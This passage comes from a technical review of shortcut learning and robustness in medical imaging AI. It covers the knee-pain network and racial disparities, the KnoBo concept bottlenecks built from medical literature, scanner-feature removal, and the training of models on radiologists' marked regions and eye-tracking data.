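The researchers removed confounds one at a time, such as differences between sites or between makes of X-ray machine, but the networks still found other patterns. A network could even predict the year in which an X-ray was taken. According to Hill in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a network that cannot learn one of these variables will learn another that it had previously ignored.

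None of this proves that the pain network took such a shortcut. Hill, Koback and Schilling caution that a network's ability to learn a variable does not show that it uses that variable in another task. But Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, reports on MIT research in which models that could predict race, sex and age from medical images seemed to use those traits as shortcuts when making diagnoses.

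### Checks on site, artefacts and race

Pierson and colleagues anticipated much of this. In their best check, they trained the network on four of the initiative's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site, so a mark found only at the test site could not have helped. On average, the score still explained 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7%. It outperformed the grade at every site. The drop from 43% to 31% may mean that the original score relied partly on differences between sites, though each of these networks also had less varied training data.

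They also compared patients who were alike in site, time of visit, age, sex, weight, history of knee injury, smoking, drinking and several other respects. Among such patients, a 1-point difference in the score corresponded to a 0.77-point difference in pain, down from 0.94. These variables accounted for 32% of the variation in the score, but most of its ability to predict pain remained after adjusting for them.

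The check for image artefacts was weaker because it relied partly on heatmaps. The published example highlights the joint and its surroundings, but the network for refried beans also came with heatmaps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes as spurious. Even a heatmap that highlights the right place can mislead. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images with various regions hidden, warns that a model may focus on the correct region without using the correct feature.

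Race is the hardest case because the main result is about race. The researchers showed that their score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, income group and education. The relevant figure fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. They concluded that the network had not simply learned to recognise race. This is right, but a network could pass this check even if part of the 43% came from recognising race.

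A small example shows how. Suppose that knee damage D is equally common in all groups, and that Black patients report 10 more points of pain for reasons outside the knee. Counting more pain as a higher number,

pain = D + 10 × Black.

Suppose also that the network detects both the damage and, to some extent, the patient's race, so it adds 4 points for Black patients:

score = D + 4 × Black.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

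pain = score + 6 × Black.

Controlling for the score therefore reduces the gap by 40%, from 10 points to 6, even though the knees in the two groups are exactly alike. Within each group, the score also predicts pain well, because it measures D.

Another of the study's experiments helps here, although the researchers ran it for a different purpose. They retrained the network after removing every Black patient from the training set. For comparison, they trained five networks on sets of the same size that kept the Black patients and left out some of the others. The network trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times as much for the other five.

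A network trained without data from Black patients cannot have learned that Black patients report more pain. Its result corresponds to about a fifth of the gap, and direct recognition of race can't easily explain this part. It could still reflect something related to race, such as weight or income, but it is better evidence than the headline figure that the grade misses some damage.

Pierson and colleagues attribute the advantage of the diverse training sets to their diversity, presumably because some painful features are more common, or look different, in Black patients' knees. But the same advantage would appear if the diverse sets let the network learn the association between race and pain. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

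### Who would qualify for surgery

The difference matters because patients with higher grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement, although the formal guideline requires only visible damage. In the initiative's data, Black patients had about 22% lower odds of having had knee surgery and more than twice the odds of taking opioids.

Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies for surgery if the patient has severe pain and the grade is at least 3. Under this rule, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. They then replaced the grade with the network's score and set the cut-off so that the same number of knees overall counted as severely damaged. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose to 22%, and the share that had severe pain but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

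They call this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would have benefited. The simulation also relies on the score, so it cannot show whether the score reflects real damage. If it does, the grade is keeping people from an operation that could help them. To the extent that the score instead reflects race or circumstances outside the knee, the new rule would recommend replacing joints that are not causing the pain.

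The researchers suggest using the score as an aid to doctors, perhaps with a heatmap beside it. Grote and Keeling also think a doctor should make the final decision, and they argue that the fairness of that decision matters more than the fairness of the algorithm. Their argument depends on doctors noticing when the algorithm is wrong. Doctors would find that difficult with a score whose basis nobody knows, and a heatmap may falsely reassure them.

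### Patients outside the initiative

Pierson and colleagues wrote that their findings would need to be confirmed in independent groups of patients. Nobody appears to have published such a test of their score. Testing on a site left out of training is a weaker substitute, according to *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a systematic review of models for a related task. All the initiative's sites followed the same imaging protocol and recruited similar patients. In the studies the review covers, models consistently did worse on outside data than on their own data.

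Most outside tests of knee models use a second research cohort, the Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study. *Self-Supervised Learning for Knee Osteoarthritis* (2026) notes that both cohorts lack racial diversity, so the second would not be ideal for studying a racial gap.

*Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more suitable collection, with 503,261 X-rays of 83,011 patients from four hospitals. Of these patients, 40% are Black. Many of the records include pain on a scale from 0 to 10. Black patients reported an average knee pain of 4.7 and white patients 3.6, so the gap also appears outside the initiative. However, the collection's grades come from a neural network that the researchers did not systematically check on these X-rays, and routine pain scores are cruder than the initiative's questionnaire.

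Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, trained new models to predict pain using 33,138 of these images. The models were off by about 2 points on average, and their errors were similar across racial groups. This shows that the approach can be repeated on more diverse patients, but we cannot tell from similar errors how much of the racial gap the predictions account for, or whether they do so by detecting damage.

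*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) examines the mismatch between pain and grade in the same collection. It sorts 20,030 patients with knee arthritis into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. In one group, the typical pain score was about 8 out of 10, although the average grade was 2.5. In another, the typical pain score was about 4 and the average grade was 2.9. Black patients made up 54% of the first group and 29% of the second.

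Patients in the high-pain group were also less likely to receive a knee replacement over time than those in the group with higher grades, even after the researchers adjusted for grade, pain, age, sex and race. The pattern that prompted the 2021 study therefore also appears in ordinary hospital records. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues used only the grades, so they could not test whether the X-rays themselves show damage that the grades leave out.

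## Medical literature as a source of concepts for X-rays and skin lesions

The knee models depended on an archive in which radiologists had recorded 18 signs of arthritis for thousands of X-rays. Few diseases have such an archive. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) instead presents KnoBo ("knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks"), a method that takes concepts from medical publications and their labels from the reports that radiologists already write.

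They were concerned that image networks may have no built-in preferences that suit medical images. To test this, they compared linear classifiers trained on an untrained network's features with ones trained on raw pixels. On everyday photographs, accuracy was 30.7% with the features and 16.0% with the pixels, so the network's structure helped even without training. On chest X-rays, accuracy was 50.6% with the features and 53.2% with the pixels. This is only a loose argument, since hospitals would use trained networks, but it suggests that some other prior might be useful.

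### From articles to concepts

The procedure starts from the names of the diagnoses, such as "atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung). A search program finds ten relevant documents in a collection of 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, condenses them into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there lung collapse?" Each question must be about something visible in the image and must not name the diagnosis. The program then uses these questions to search for more documents, from which GPT-4 writes more questions.

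GPT-4 also filters out duplicates, questions that cannot be answered from an image, and questions with too few positive or negative examples. The search continues until it has produced about 200 questions, and the researchers keep the 150 that a classifier can answer most accurately. This favours signs that are common and easy to detect, so rare signs can drop out, as they did from the list for knees.

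Each question then needs its own classifier. For chest X-rays, the researchers used a public collection of 377,110 images with radiologists' reports. A smaller language model reads 2,000 reports per question, half of them chosen for similar wording and half at random, and judges whether each report implies a yes. A logistic regression learns to predict these answers from features that a pretrained network extracts from the images. Using only 100 reports per question lowered the overall score on X-rays from 73.7 to 72.1. (The overall score averages accuracy on ordinary data with accuracy on the special datasets described below.)

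No comparable collection of reports exists for skin lesions, so GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote descriptions of 56,590 photographs. The skin concepts come from medical literature, but their labels therefore come from a general-purpose model rather than dermatologists.

### Expected signs as a prior

The last part is a linear layer, which computes the diagnosis from the 150 estimated probabilities. Training it minimises

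cross-entropy + (1/NK) Σᵧ Σ꜀ |tanh(Wᵧ꜀) − Sᵧ꜀|

N is the number of diagnoses, K is the number of concepts, and Wᵧ꜀ is the weight of concept c for diagnosis y. A language model supplies the expected sign Sᵧ꜀, which is +1 if the concept should count in favour of the diagnosis and −1 if it should count against it. The function tanh maps any weight to a value between −1 and 1.

If the expected sign is +1, a weight of 0 contributes 1 to the sum, a weight of 1 contributes 0.24, and a weight of −1 contributes 1.76. The term thus penalizes the model for ignoring a concept, and penalizes it more for using the concept with the wrong sign. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues only discouraged reliance on irrelevant features, whereas this term also encourages reliance on the listed concepts. It has no setting for a concept that doesn't matter, because every expected sign is either +1 or −1.

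The constraint is soft, whereas some models of patient records forbid a wrong sign altogether. With two diagnoses and 150 concepts, the sum is divided by 300, so changing one weight from 1 to −1 adds only about 0.005 to the loss. The training data can easily outweigh this penalty for any single concept. Removing the constraint lowered the overall score from 73.7 to 71.7 on X-rays, but only from 78.2 to 78.1 on skin lesions.

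### Ten reversed links

Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on ten datasets with planted shortcuts. Each dataset has two diagnoses, and in the training images each diagnosis comes from only one group of patients. For example, all the malignant lesions might come from a hospital in Vienna and all the benign ones from a hospital in Barcelona. In the out-of-distribution test images, this pairing is reversed. Guessing would score 50% on either test. A model that relied only on the hospital would score 100% in distribution and 0% out of distribution, while one that relied only on the lesion would score about the same on both.

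The end-to-end model in the table is a large image network that the researchers pretrained on medical images and then trained fully on each dataset. The figures are accuracy in percent.

| What predicts the diagnosis in training | End-to-end, in distribution | End-to-end, link reversed | KnoBo, in distribution | KnoBo, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chest X-rays** | | | | |
| Sex | 97.0 | 30.9 | 88.6 | 78.6 |
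| Age | 97.4 | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.8 |
| Standing or lying down | 99.7 | 2.7 | 95.7 | 45.3 |
| Race | 89.4 | 48.2 | 84.0 | 79.0 |
| Source of the X-ray | 99.9 | 0.1 | 91.6 | 52.3 |
| Average | 96.7 | 17.0 | 89.7 | 58.8 |
| **Skin lesions** | | | | |
| Sex | 92.0 | 69.0 | 84.0 | 79.7 |
| Age | 95.0 | 61.3 | 88.0 | 67.7 |
| Head or limbs | 94.8 | 38.3 | 80.7 | 58.8 |
| Skin colour | 96.9 | 59.2 | 89.2 | 75.8 |
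| Hospital | 99.2 | 10.0 | 88.2 | 77.5 |
| Average | 95.6 | 47.6 | 86.0 | 70.5 |

KnoBo did better than the end-to-end model every time a link was reversed, by an average of 41.8 percentage points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin lesions. It did worse every time in distribution, as one would expect from a model that uses the shortcut less.

KnoBo still used the shortcut, though. With the age link reversed, it classified only 38.8% of the X-rays correctly, which is worse than chance. It also did worse than chance when the link with the patient's position was reversed, and barely better than chance when the link with the X-ray's source was. The list of concepts may be part of the reason. Some legitimate signs, such as an enlarged heart, presumably become more common with age, so a linear layer could predict a patient's age from them. The estimated probabilities may also carry information about age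 themselves, since concept bottlenecks tend to leak information.

One of the shortcuts was also a listed concept. Two medical students reviewed 30 questions from each of ten lists that the researchers had compiled from various sources. They judged some questions irrelevant to diagnosis, including "Is the lesion located on the surface of extremities?" and one about lesions on the face and scalp. Both concern lesion location, which was the shortcut planted in the dataset with the head-or-limbs link. KnoBo had its weakest skin-lesion result on that dataset, although the PubMed list it used may not have contained these two questions.

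### Where the gain came from

KnoBo differs from the end-to-end model in several ways, and comparisons with the other models in the study help separate the effects of these differences. The next table gives average accuracy in percent. "Ordinary" refers to ten additional datasets, five per image type, with no planted link.

| Model | X-rays, in distribution | X-rays, link reversed | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, in distribution | Skin, link reversed | Skin, ordinary |
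|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear layer on a frozen network | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Concept labels, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| Concepts plus a side channel | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

Training only a linear layer on the frozen pretrained network's features already raised accuracy from 17.0% to 30.7% on X-rays where the link between the shortcut and the label was reversed. Freezing the network keeps its weights from adjusting to detect the shortcut, which they can do in end-to-end training.

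The model without a bottleneck learned from the same concept labels as KnoBo. The researchers used those labels to fine-tune the image network, then predicted the diagnosis from the network's features without restricting the prediction to the concepts. This model reached 55.1% on X-rays, only 3.7 points below KnoBo, so most of the protection there seems to come from teaching the network about medical signs, and fairly little from limiting what the diagnosis can depend on. The bottleneck mattered more for skin lesions, where it made a difference of 11.4 points. The bottleneck also made the model more accurate on ordinary X-rays.

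The clearest evidence that the restriction matters comes from a model that uses KnoBo's 150 concepts but adds a side channel, a black-box predictor that corrects the errors left by the concepts. With the planted link reversed, this model's accuracy on X-rays was 30.6%, almost the same as that of a frozen network with no concepts. This is probably because the link always holds in the training images, so the predictor can use it to correct every error the concepts make there.

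The comparison is not perfectly clean, because this model measured each concept by the similarity between the image and the concept's wording, whereas KnoBo used trained classifiers. Still, the side-channel model and the frozen network were within 1.4 points of each other on all five X-ray datasets, which suggests that the side channel dominated the predictions. The free units that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends are also a side channel, and these results show how badly one can go wrong when the strongest unlisted signal is a shortcut. (The model here lacked Espinosa Zarlenga's extra training term, but that term does nothing to stop free units from using a shortcut.)

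The same side channel gave the highest accuracy on ordinary X-rays, 74.7%, so selecting models by ordinary test accuracy would favour one that fails when the link reverses.

### How much the literature contributes

The researchers built KnoBo's concept lists from PubMed and, for comparison, from medical textbooks, Wikipedia, the clinical reference StatPearls, and GPT-4 without any documents. Overall scores ranged from 72.4 to 73.7 on X-rays and from 77.7 to 78.2 on skin lesions. PubMed scored highest on both, but GPT-4 alone came within a point of it and did slightly better than the textbooks on X-rays. GPT-4's training data presumably included much of this literature.

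The documents make the concepts easier to check because each question comes with the sentence GPT-4 took it from. A doctor can trace "Does the lesion have a waxy appearance?" to a passage in a textbook. The medical students gave the lists average scores of 3.7 to 3.9 out of 4 for relevance, but only 2.7 to 3.3 for whether one could verify the concept from the image. One question asked whether the lesion had changed in size over time, which a single photograph cannot show.

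How much ordinary accuracy KnoBo lost depended on the type of image. On ordinary X-rays, it was more accurate than the end-to-end model and 0.7 points behind the frozen network. On ordinary skin images, it scored 78.1%, compared with 84.3% for the end-to-end model, and on the widely used HAM10000 collection the gap was almost 9 points. Yang and colleagues blame the machine-written descriptions, which gave the concept classifiers poorer labels. That is plausible, but the skin concepts may also omit real signals, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

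De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found concept lists written by language models inadequate for skin lesions too. Some of the concepts, such as "warm to the touch", were not visual. Their method instead takes concepts from a trained network, using a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the network's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. A language model then names the features and labels examples of them. When about five concepts had to account for nearly all of each prediction, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 64.6% for a list written by a language model.

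A network's own features should predict well, since the network learned them for that purpose, but they can include its shortcuts. De Santis and colleagues did not test their models on data from changed conditions. The KnoBo study illustrates the risk with a comparison model that selected its concepts separately for each dataset, using the training images, and reached only 34.8% on X-rays with a reversed link.

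### Controls with meaningless concepts

If the medical content of the concepts is what protects KnoBo, replacing them with meaningless ones should remove the protection. Yang and colleagues did not run that test, but they did compare random subsets of the concepts with equally large random subsets of the frozen network's features, and the concepts did better at every size. So the gain doesn't come merely from giving the linear layer fewer inputs. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the concepts' meaning from the benefit of training 150 classifiers on a large outside collection. A stricter control would train the same classifiers after shuffling the answers among the questions or the reports.

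Such controls matter because even meaningless concepts can leak information, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that this leakage grows with the number of concepts. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), a design intended to limit leakage still reached 75% accuracy with random concepts when classifying photographs into ten categories, where guessing gives 10%.

De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts for bird photographs with random words. One existing method labels each concept only on images of the species it supposedly describes, so learning a concept is nearly the same as learning the species. With that method, a model using just one or two random words per prediction was almost as accurate as a black-box model. When they instead labelled every concept on all images, real concepts did slightly better than random words, but only if each prediction had to rely on a few of them.

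KnoBo avoids the labelling problem because its concept labels come from reports on other patients. Earlier studies cited by De Santis and colleagues found that random words can match the ordinary accuracy of real concepts when there are at least half as many concepts as image features. KnoBo has 150 concepts, well below half of the 768 features that a network of this kind typically supplies. But its main claim depends on how a bottleneck with random concepts would do under a reversed link, which is unknown.

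### Milder changes

Hospitals rarely have data in which every sick patient is old and every healthy one young, and they even more rarely go on to encounter the exact opposite. Weaker links do less damage. *MIMM-X* (2025) tested chest X-rays in which sex, age and one other factor were partly linked to fluid around the lungs. When the links were inverted, an ordinary network's score fell from 85.4% to 57.4%. A method that separates information about these factors from information about the disease, without using a list of concepts, fell from 81.7% to 70.2%. Rebalancing the training data gave 74.2% with the original links and 69.4% with the inverted ones. On balanced test data, all three scored between 71% and 73%.

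Both remedies require someone to know which factors are misleading and to have recorded them for each patient. KnoBo has the advantage of requiring neither. But when the misleading factor is as obvious as sex or age, rebalancing is far simpler than building 150 classifiers.

In *MedXAI*, Urooj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tested clinical knowledge on naturally occurring differences between image collections. They graded diabetic eye disease in four public collections of retinal photographs, training on three and testing on the fourth. An image network averaged 61.2% accuracy. A model that used clinical features, such as bleeding and fatty deposits found by a detector, averaged about 64%. A decision tree that combined the two kinds of model reached 67.95%, compared with 65.5% for the best competing method.

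The image network here is a side channel, yet it helped, probably because much of the information it used from the retinal photographs was still informative in the new collection. In the KnoBo study, the planted links reversed. Whether to allow a side channel therefore depends on which kind of change a hospital expects. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also reports mixed results for birds and other natural images. Its concept bottlenecks were sensitive to different changes than ordinary classifiers were, and were not uniformly more robust.

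A medically relevant cue isn't always useful. When Urooj and colleagues added measurements of the shape and width of retinal veins to the clinical features, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 72.5%. They suggest that these measurements vary too much between collections. But the 84.7% matches their result within a single collection, so inaccurate vein measurements may be a better explanation.

### Predictive patterns that no textbook lists

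Networks also use patterns that doctors can't describe because people can't see them. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, isolated such patterns in five collections of medical images. They took images that a network classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255, until the network chose a different class that they had picked at random. They then labeled each image with that wrong class and trained a new network on the relabeled images.

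To a specialist, this training set would look like the original images with the wrong labels. Only the invisible changes were consistently linked to the labels. But on unaltered test images with the correct labels, the new network identified tissue types with 59.2% balanced accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. For pneumonia it reached 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Mouton and colleagues also trained networks to keep their predictions stable under such small changes, which discourages reliance on the invisible patterns. On tissue slides, this training lowered balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% on ordinary test images but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on images with added noise, blur, compression and similar defects. On retinal scans, it fell from 82.9% to 72.6% on ordinary images and rose from 27.7% to 60.9% on degraded ones. For pneumonia, however, the training did not help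 on degraded X-rays.

These patterns are hard to classify as either shortcuts or blind spots. They are real signals that experts miss, as long as the images come from the same source, but many stop working when image quality changes. A list of visible concepts is meant to exclude them, so some loss of ordinary accuracy is expected. However, the images were only 32 pixels wide and the defects were artificial, so the size of this trade-off may be different in a clinic.

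### Radiologists' descriptions at a second hospital

In a Korean study, *Prediction of germline BRCA mutation using clinicopathologic, MRI semantic, and radiomics features*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared features that radiologists describe with features that software computes. They wanted to predict which breast cancer patients carry an inherited BRCA mutation, so that doctors could prioritise them for genetic testing. They trained six types of model on 270 patients from one hospital, 30 of them carriers, and tested them on 222 patients from another, 33 of them carriers.

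Two radiologists described each MRI scan in standard terms, noting, for example, whether there was swelling around the tumour. Software computed measurements of the tumour's shape, brightness and texture. The models could also use clinical data, such as the patient's age and the tumour's grade. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six types of model, with the computed features taken from contrast-enhanced images.

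| Features | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' descriptions | 0.40–0.54 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Computed features | 0.65–0.72 | 0.55–0.62 |
| Clinical data | 0.58–0.73 | 0.51–0.73 |
| Clinical data and descriptions | 0.51–0.64 | 0.64–0.77 |
| All three | 0.57–0.67 | 0.54–0.72 |

The computed features were much less useful at the second hospital. The radiologists' descriptions did not become less useful, but only because they were close to chance at both hospitals when used on their own.

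Adding the descriptions to the clinical data made all six models worse at the first hospital and better at the second. The best of them, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), improved from 0.73 to 0.77 at the second hospital, but fell to 0.59 when the researchers added the computed features as well. We would hope to see this pattern if experts' cues, unlike computed features, transfer between hospitals.

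The numbers are too small to establish this. Each test at the first hospital included only about six carriers. The six models at the second hospital were all tested on the same 33 carriers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The computed features may have failed because the researchers used all of them, which was too many for 30 training cases. The model with the AUROC of 0.77 identified only 3% of the carriers at the second hospital when it used the cut-off chosen at the first, so it could not have been used there without adjustment.

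The radiologists' descriptions also changed between hospitals. Radiologists recorded bright areas inside the tumour for 27% of patients at the first hospital and 52% at the second.

### Removing scanner-specific features without an expert

A list of concepts specifies what a model may use. The alternative is to find and remove the features that depend on the equipment. A person can sometimes recognise these features once they are named. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that relied heavily on a concept named "wiring" when asked to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The concept turned out to mean pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads.

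Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tried to do without the person. They wanted to use tissue samples from prostate cancer patients at a Hamburg hospital to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. For 8,141 samples, they had matching images from two different scanners. A sparse autoencoder converted the output of a pretrained network into 3,840 features, and they trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from these features. They then set the features that most strongly indicated the second scanner to zero and trained the relapse model on the remaining features, using only images from the first scanner.

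A few features may be enough. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, recovered up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance with ten features. In the prostate study, removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features left the average AUROC on the two scanners at 0.692, slightly above the 0.684 of a model that used the pretrained network directly.

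The robustness test used tissue prepared in four other ways, such as cut thinner or thicker, that none of the models had been trained on. The average AUROC across these preparations rose only from 0.614 to 0.622, and for thin sections it fell from 0.605 to 0.586. Knowing which features differ between two scanners evidently does little to predict how a thinner slice will look.

The gain also depended on how many features the researchers removed. On the two familiar scanners, removing 256 worked best, but in the unfamiliar conditions this gave 0.610, slightly worse than the original model. A hospital with images from only those two scanners would have had no reason to remove 3,500.

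## Training image models to look where clinicians look

Clinicians can also show a model what matters without describing it, by outlining the part of an image that decided the diagnosis or by reading the image while an eye tracker records where they look. Eye movements may capture some of the knowledge that Polanyi thought experts could not put into words. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, note that radiologists check a chest X-ray in a set order but do not always report the normal findings. When they see a hazy patch at the base of the left lung, they also look at the same place on the right. An eye tracker records that comparison even if the report mentions only the left lung.

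### From a region to a loss

To train on a clinician's region, one needs a measure of how far the model's attention differs from it. Most methods start by computing a heatmap, often with a technique called Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer of an image network has many channels, each of which responds to some pattern and records where in the image that pattern occurs. Let Aᶜᵢⱼ be the activity of channel c at position (i, j), and s the model's score for the diagnosis. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight,

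w꜀ = average over all positions of ∂s/∂Aᶜᵢⱼ,

and the heatmap is

Hᵢⱼ = max(0, Σ꜀ w꜀ Aᶜᵢⱼ).

In a simplified example, an X-ray of a collapsed lung is divided into four squares. One channel responds to the dark band along the lung's edge and has a weight of 0.4. Another responds to tubes and has a weight of 0.8. A radiologist has marked the two upper squares, where the dark band is.

| Square | Edge channel | Tube channel | Heatmap | Radiologist's mask |
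|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Upper right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The Dice score measures the overlap between heatmap and mask. It is twice the heat inside the mask, divided by the total heat plus the size of the mask:

2 × (0.4 + 0.2) / (1.4 + 2) = 0.35.

A perfect match would score 1, so the mismatch is 0.65. Training then minimises

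error on the diagnosis + α × (1 − Dice).

If the weights change to 0.8 for the edge and 0.2 for the tube, the heatmap becomes 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0.2, and the Dice score rises to 2.4/3.4, or 0.71. With α = 0.1, the higher score lowers the loss by about 0.035, about as much as raising the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.90 to 0.93. The constraint is therefore soft, because relying on the tube still lowers the total loss if it improves the diagnosis by more than that.

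In the same example, doubling every value in the original heatmap raises the Dice score from 0.35 to 0.5, although the model's attention has not moved. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) prevents this by rescaling each heatmap to run from 0 to 1. It also replaces Dice with the share of the hottest half of the map that lies inside the marked area. Radiologists often draw boxes that include healthy tissue, and Dice would reward the model for spreading its attention over the whole box.

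Transformers, a newer type of network, divide an image into patches and combine them using attention weights. Researchers can compare these weights with the region where clinicians look without computing gradients first.

### Eye-tracking records

Eye trackers usually record at least 60 positions per second. Software first reduces these to fixations, the points where the eyes rest (Beckmann and Risse, 2026, *FixationFormer*). Most methods then turn the fixations into a heatmap, which can replace a drawn region. Some recordings are less trustworthy than others, so *Eyes on the Image* (2025) weights each recording by factors that include the density and spread of its fixations.

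Gaze can be recorded without asking radiologists to draw regions on the image, but it includes their searching as well as the evidence they found. A radiologist may look at a spot for a long time because it shows disease or because disease there was hard to rule out. The regions she draws include only what she judged to be evidence of disease.

Gaze data seems to help most when images are scarce. *Follow My Eye* (2022) trained networks to grade osteoarthritis using 400 images and 100 gaze maps, and found that the networks overfitted less with the gaze maps than without them.

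Lee and colleagues used gaze data on a larger scale to train GazeX, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. They trained it on more than 30,000 key frames from five radiologists' eye-tracking records, and it learned where radiologists look for each finding and in what order. On test images, its predicted horizontal and vertical gaze positions each had a correlation of 0.63 with the radiologists' actual positions. For a general model trained only on boxes around the gaze points, the correlations were 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically.

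The radiologists' gaze paths agreed only moderately, with correlations averaging 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically on 41 X-rays that all five had read. The radiologists spent the most time on the lungs and heart and much less on the edges of the image, so a model that copies them may also neglect the edges.

Removing the parts of GazeX that learn the path and order of gaze made its reports less accurate. This suggests that the gaze training helped, but removing a part also removes a whole training task, so the radiologists' particular paths may not have been the reason. GazeX also reported some findings that individual radiologists had missed. But the reference standard was what most of the five radiologists had reported, so a correct finding that most of them overlooked could not count in the model's favor.

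Beckmann and Risse's own model takes the gaze record as an input alongside the image, so a hospital could use it only on images that a radiologist has already looked at. Their experiments also show that results on small gaze collections can be fragile. An earlier gaze model had a published accuracy of 83.2% on a collection of about 1,000 X-rays, but it scored 71.0% when they reran it with their own training procedure. This 12-point drop is almost twice the gap between the highest and lowest of the other accuracies they list for that collection.

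### Guidance with few images and with many

*Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (Wang, Uddin and Santosh, 2026) added the Dice penalty to a few-shot classifier, which averages the network's representations of a few labelled examples from each class, then assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. The table gives accuracy in percent for three-class tasks, where guessing would score about 33%.

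| Images | Unguided, 1 example | Guided, 1 example | Unguided, 5 examples | Guided, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours (MRI) | 75.2 | 79.0 | 89.2 | 92.1 |
| Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | 42.2 | 41.8 | 56.2 | 76.1 |
| Chest X-rays (COVID-19) | 40.8 | 39.4 | 51.0 | 62.1 |

The 20-point gain on VinDr-CXR is the most striking and the hardest to explain. With three examples per class, guidance raised accuracy there by only 2 points and lowered the average AUROC. Each figure comes from the best of several training set-ups, which may have exaggerated some differences.

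The study's headline comparison, 76% accuracy against 57% on the brain scans, concerns a different question. Wang and colleagues first trained a guided model on 200 random images, then added 480 more in four rounds. They either picked the new images at random or chose those with the highest value of

λ × uncertainty + (1 − λ) × mismatch with the radiologist's region.

Choosing images by this score gave the 76%. Both versions started from the same guided model, so the result shows the value of selecting images well but provides little evidence about guidance itself. The score requires a radiologist to mark a region on every candidate image, including those never chosen. The method therefore suits collections that already have these regions, and would not reduce the amount of drawing a radiologist has to do.

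Faruqui and Dubey used the same VinDr-CXR collection but had far more images for each task. They trained 224 networks to detect seven conditions, with about 1,000 to 3,000 positive cases of each. Guidance concentrated the heatmaps on the marked areas, but accuracy stayed about the same. As α rose from 0.25 to 1, the median accuracy was stable and the mean fell slightly, because a few models got much worse. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison with the few-shot study, but the pattern fits the idea that a constraint acts as a prior, which matters less as data accumulate.

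Training a model to match regions marked by radiologists may also add little over a constraint that needs no radiologist. In *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared two additions to the loss. One penalises the model when its attention doesn't match the radiologists' regions, and the other penalises it for having similar attention maps for different diseases. They trained on 3,025 X-rays showing four common conditions and tested on 553.

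| Added to the loss | AUROC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.881 | 68.2 |
| Radiologists' regions | 0.884 | 66.9 |
| Separate maps for each disease | 0.893 | 67.6 |
| Both | 0.893 | 69.4 |

The entire improvement in AUROC came with the term that needs no input from radiologists. The combination had the best F1 score, but F1 varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs, so the differences could be due to chance. Shu and colleagues argue that human-provided regions are still useful for keeping a self-supervised model from relying on shortcuts. This is plausible, but showing it would require a test with a known shortcut.

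### When clinicians mark different regions

Suppose three radiologists mark the four-square X-ray. The first marks both upper squares, the second only the upper left, and the third both squares on the left. Merging all their marks gives a region of three squares, while keeping only the squares that at least half of them marked leaves just the upper left.

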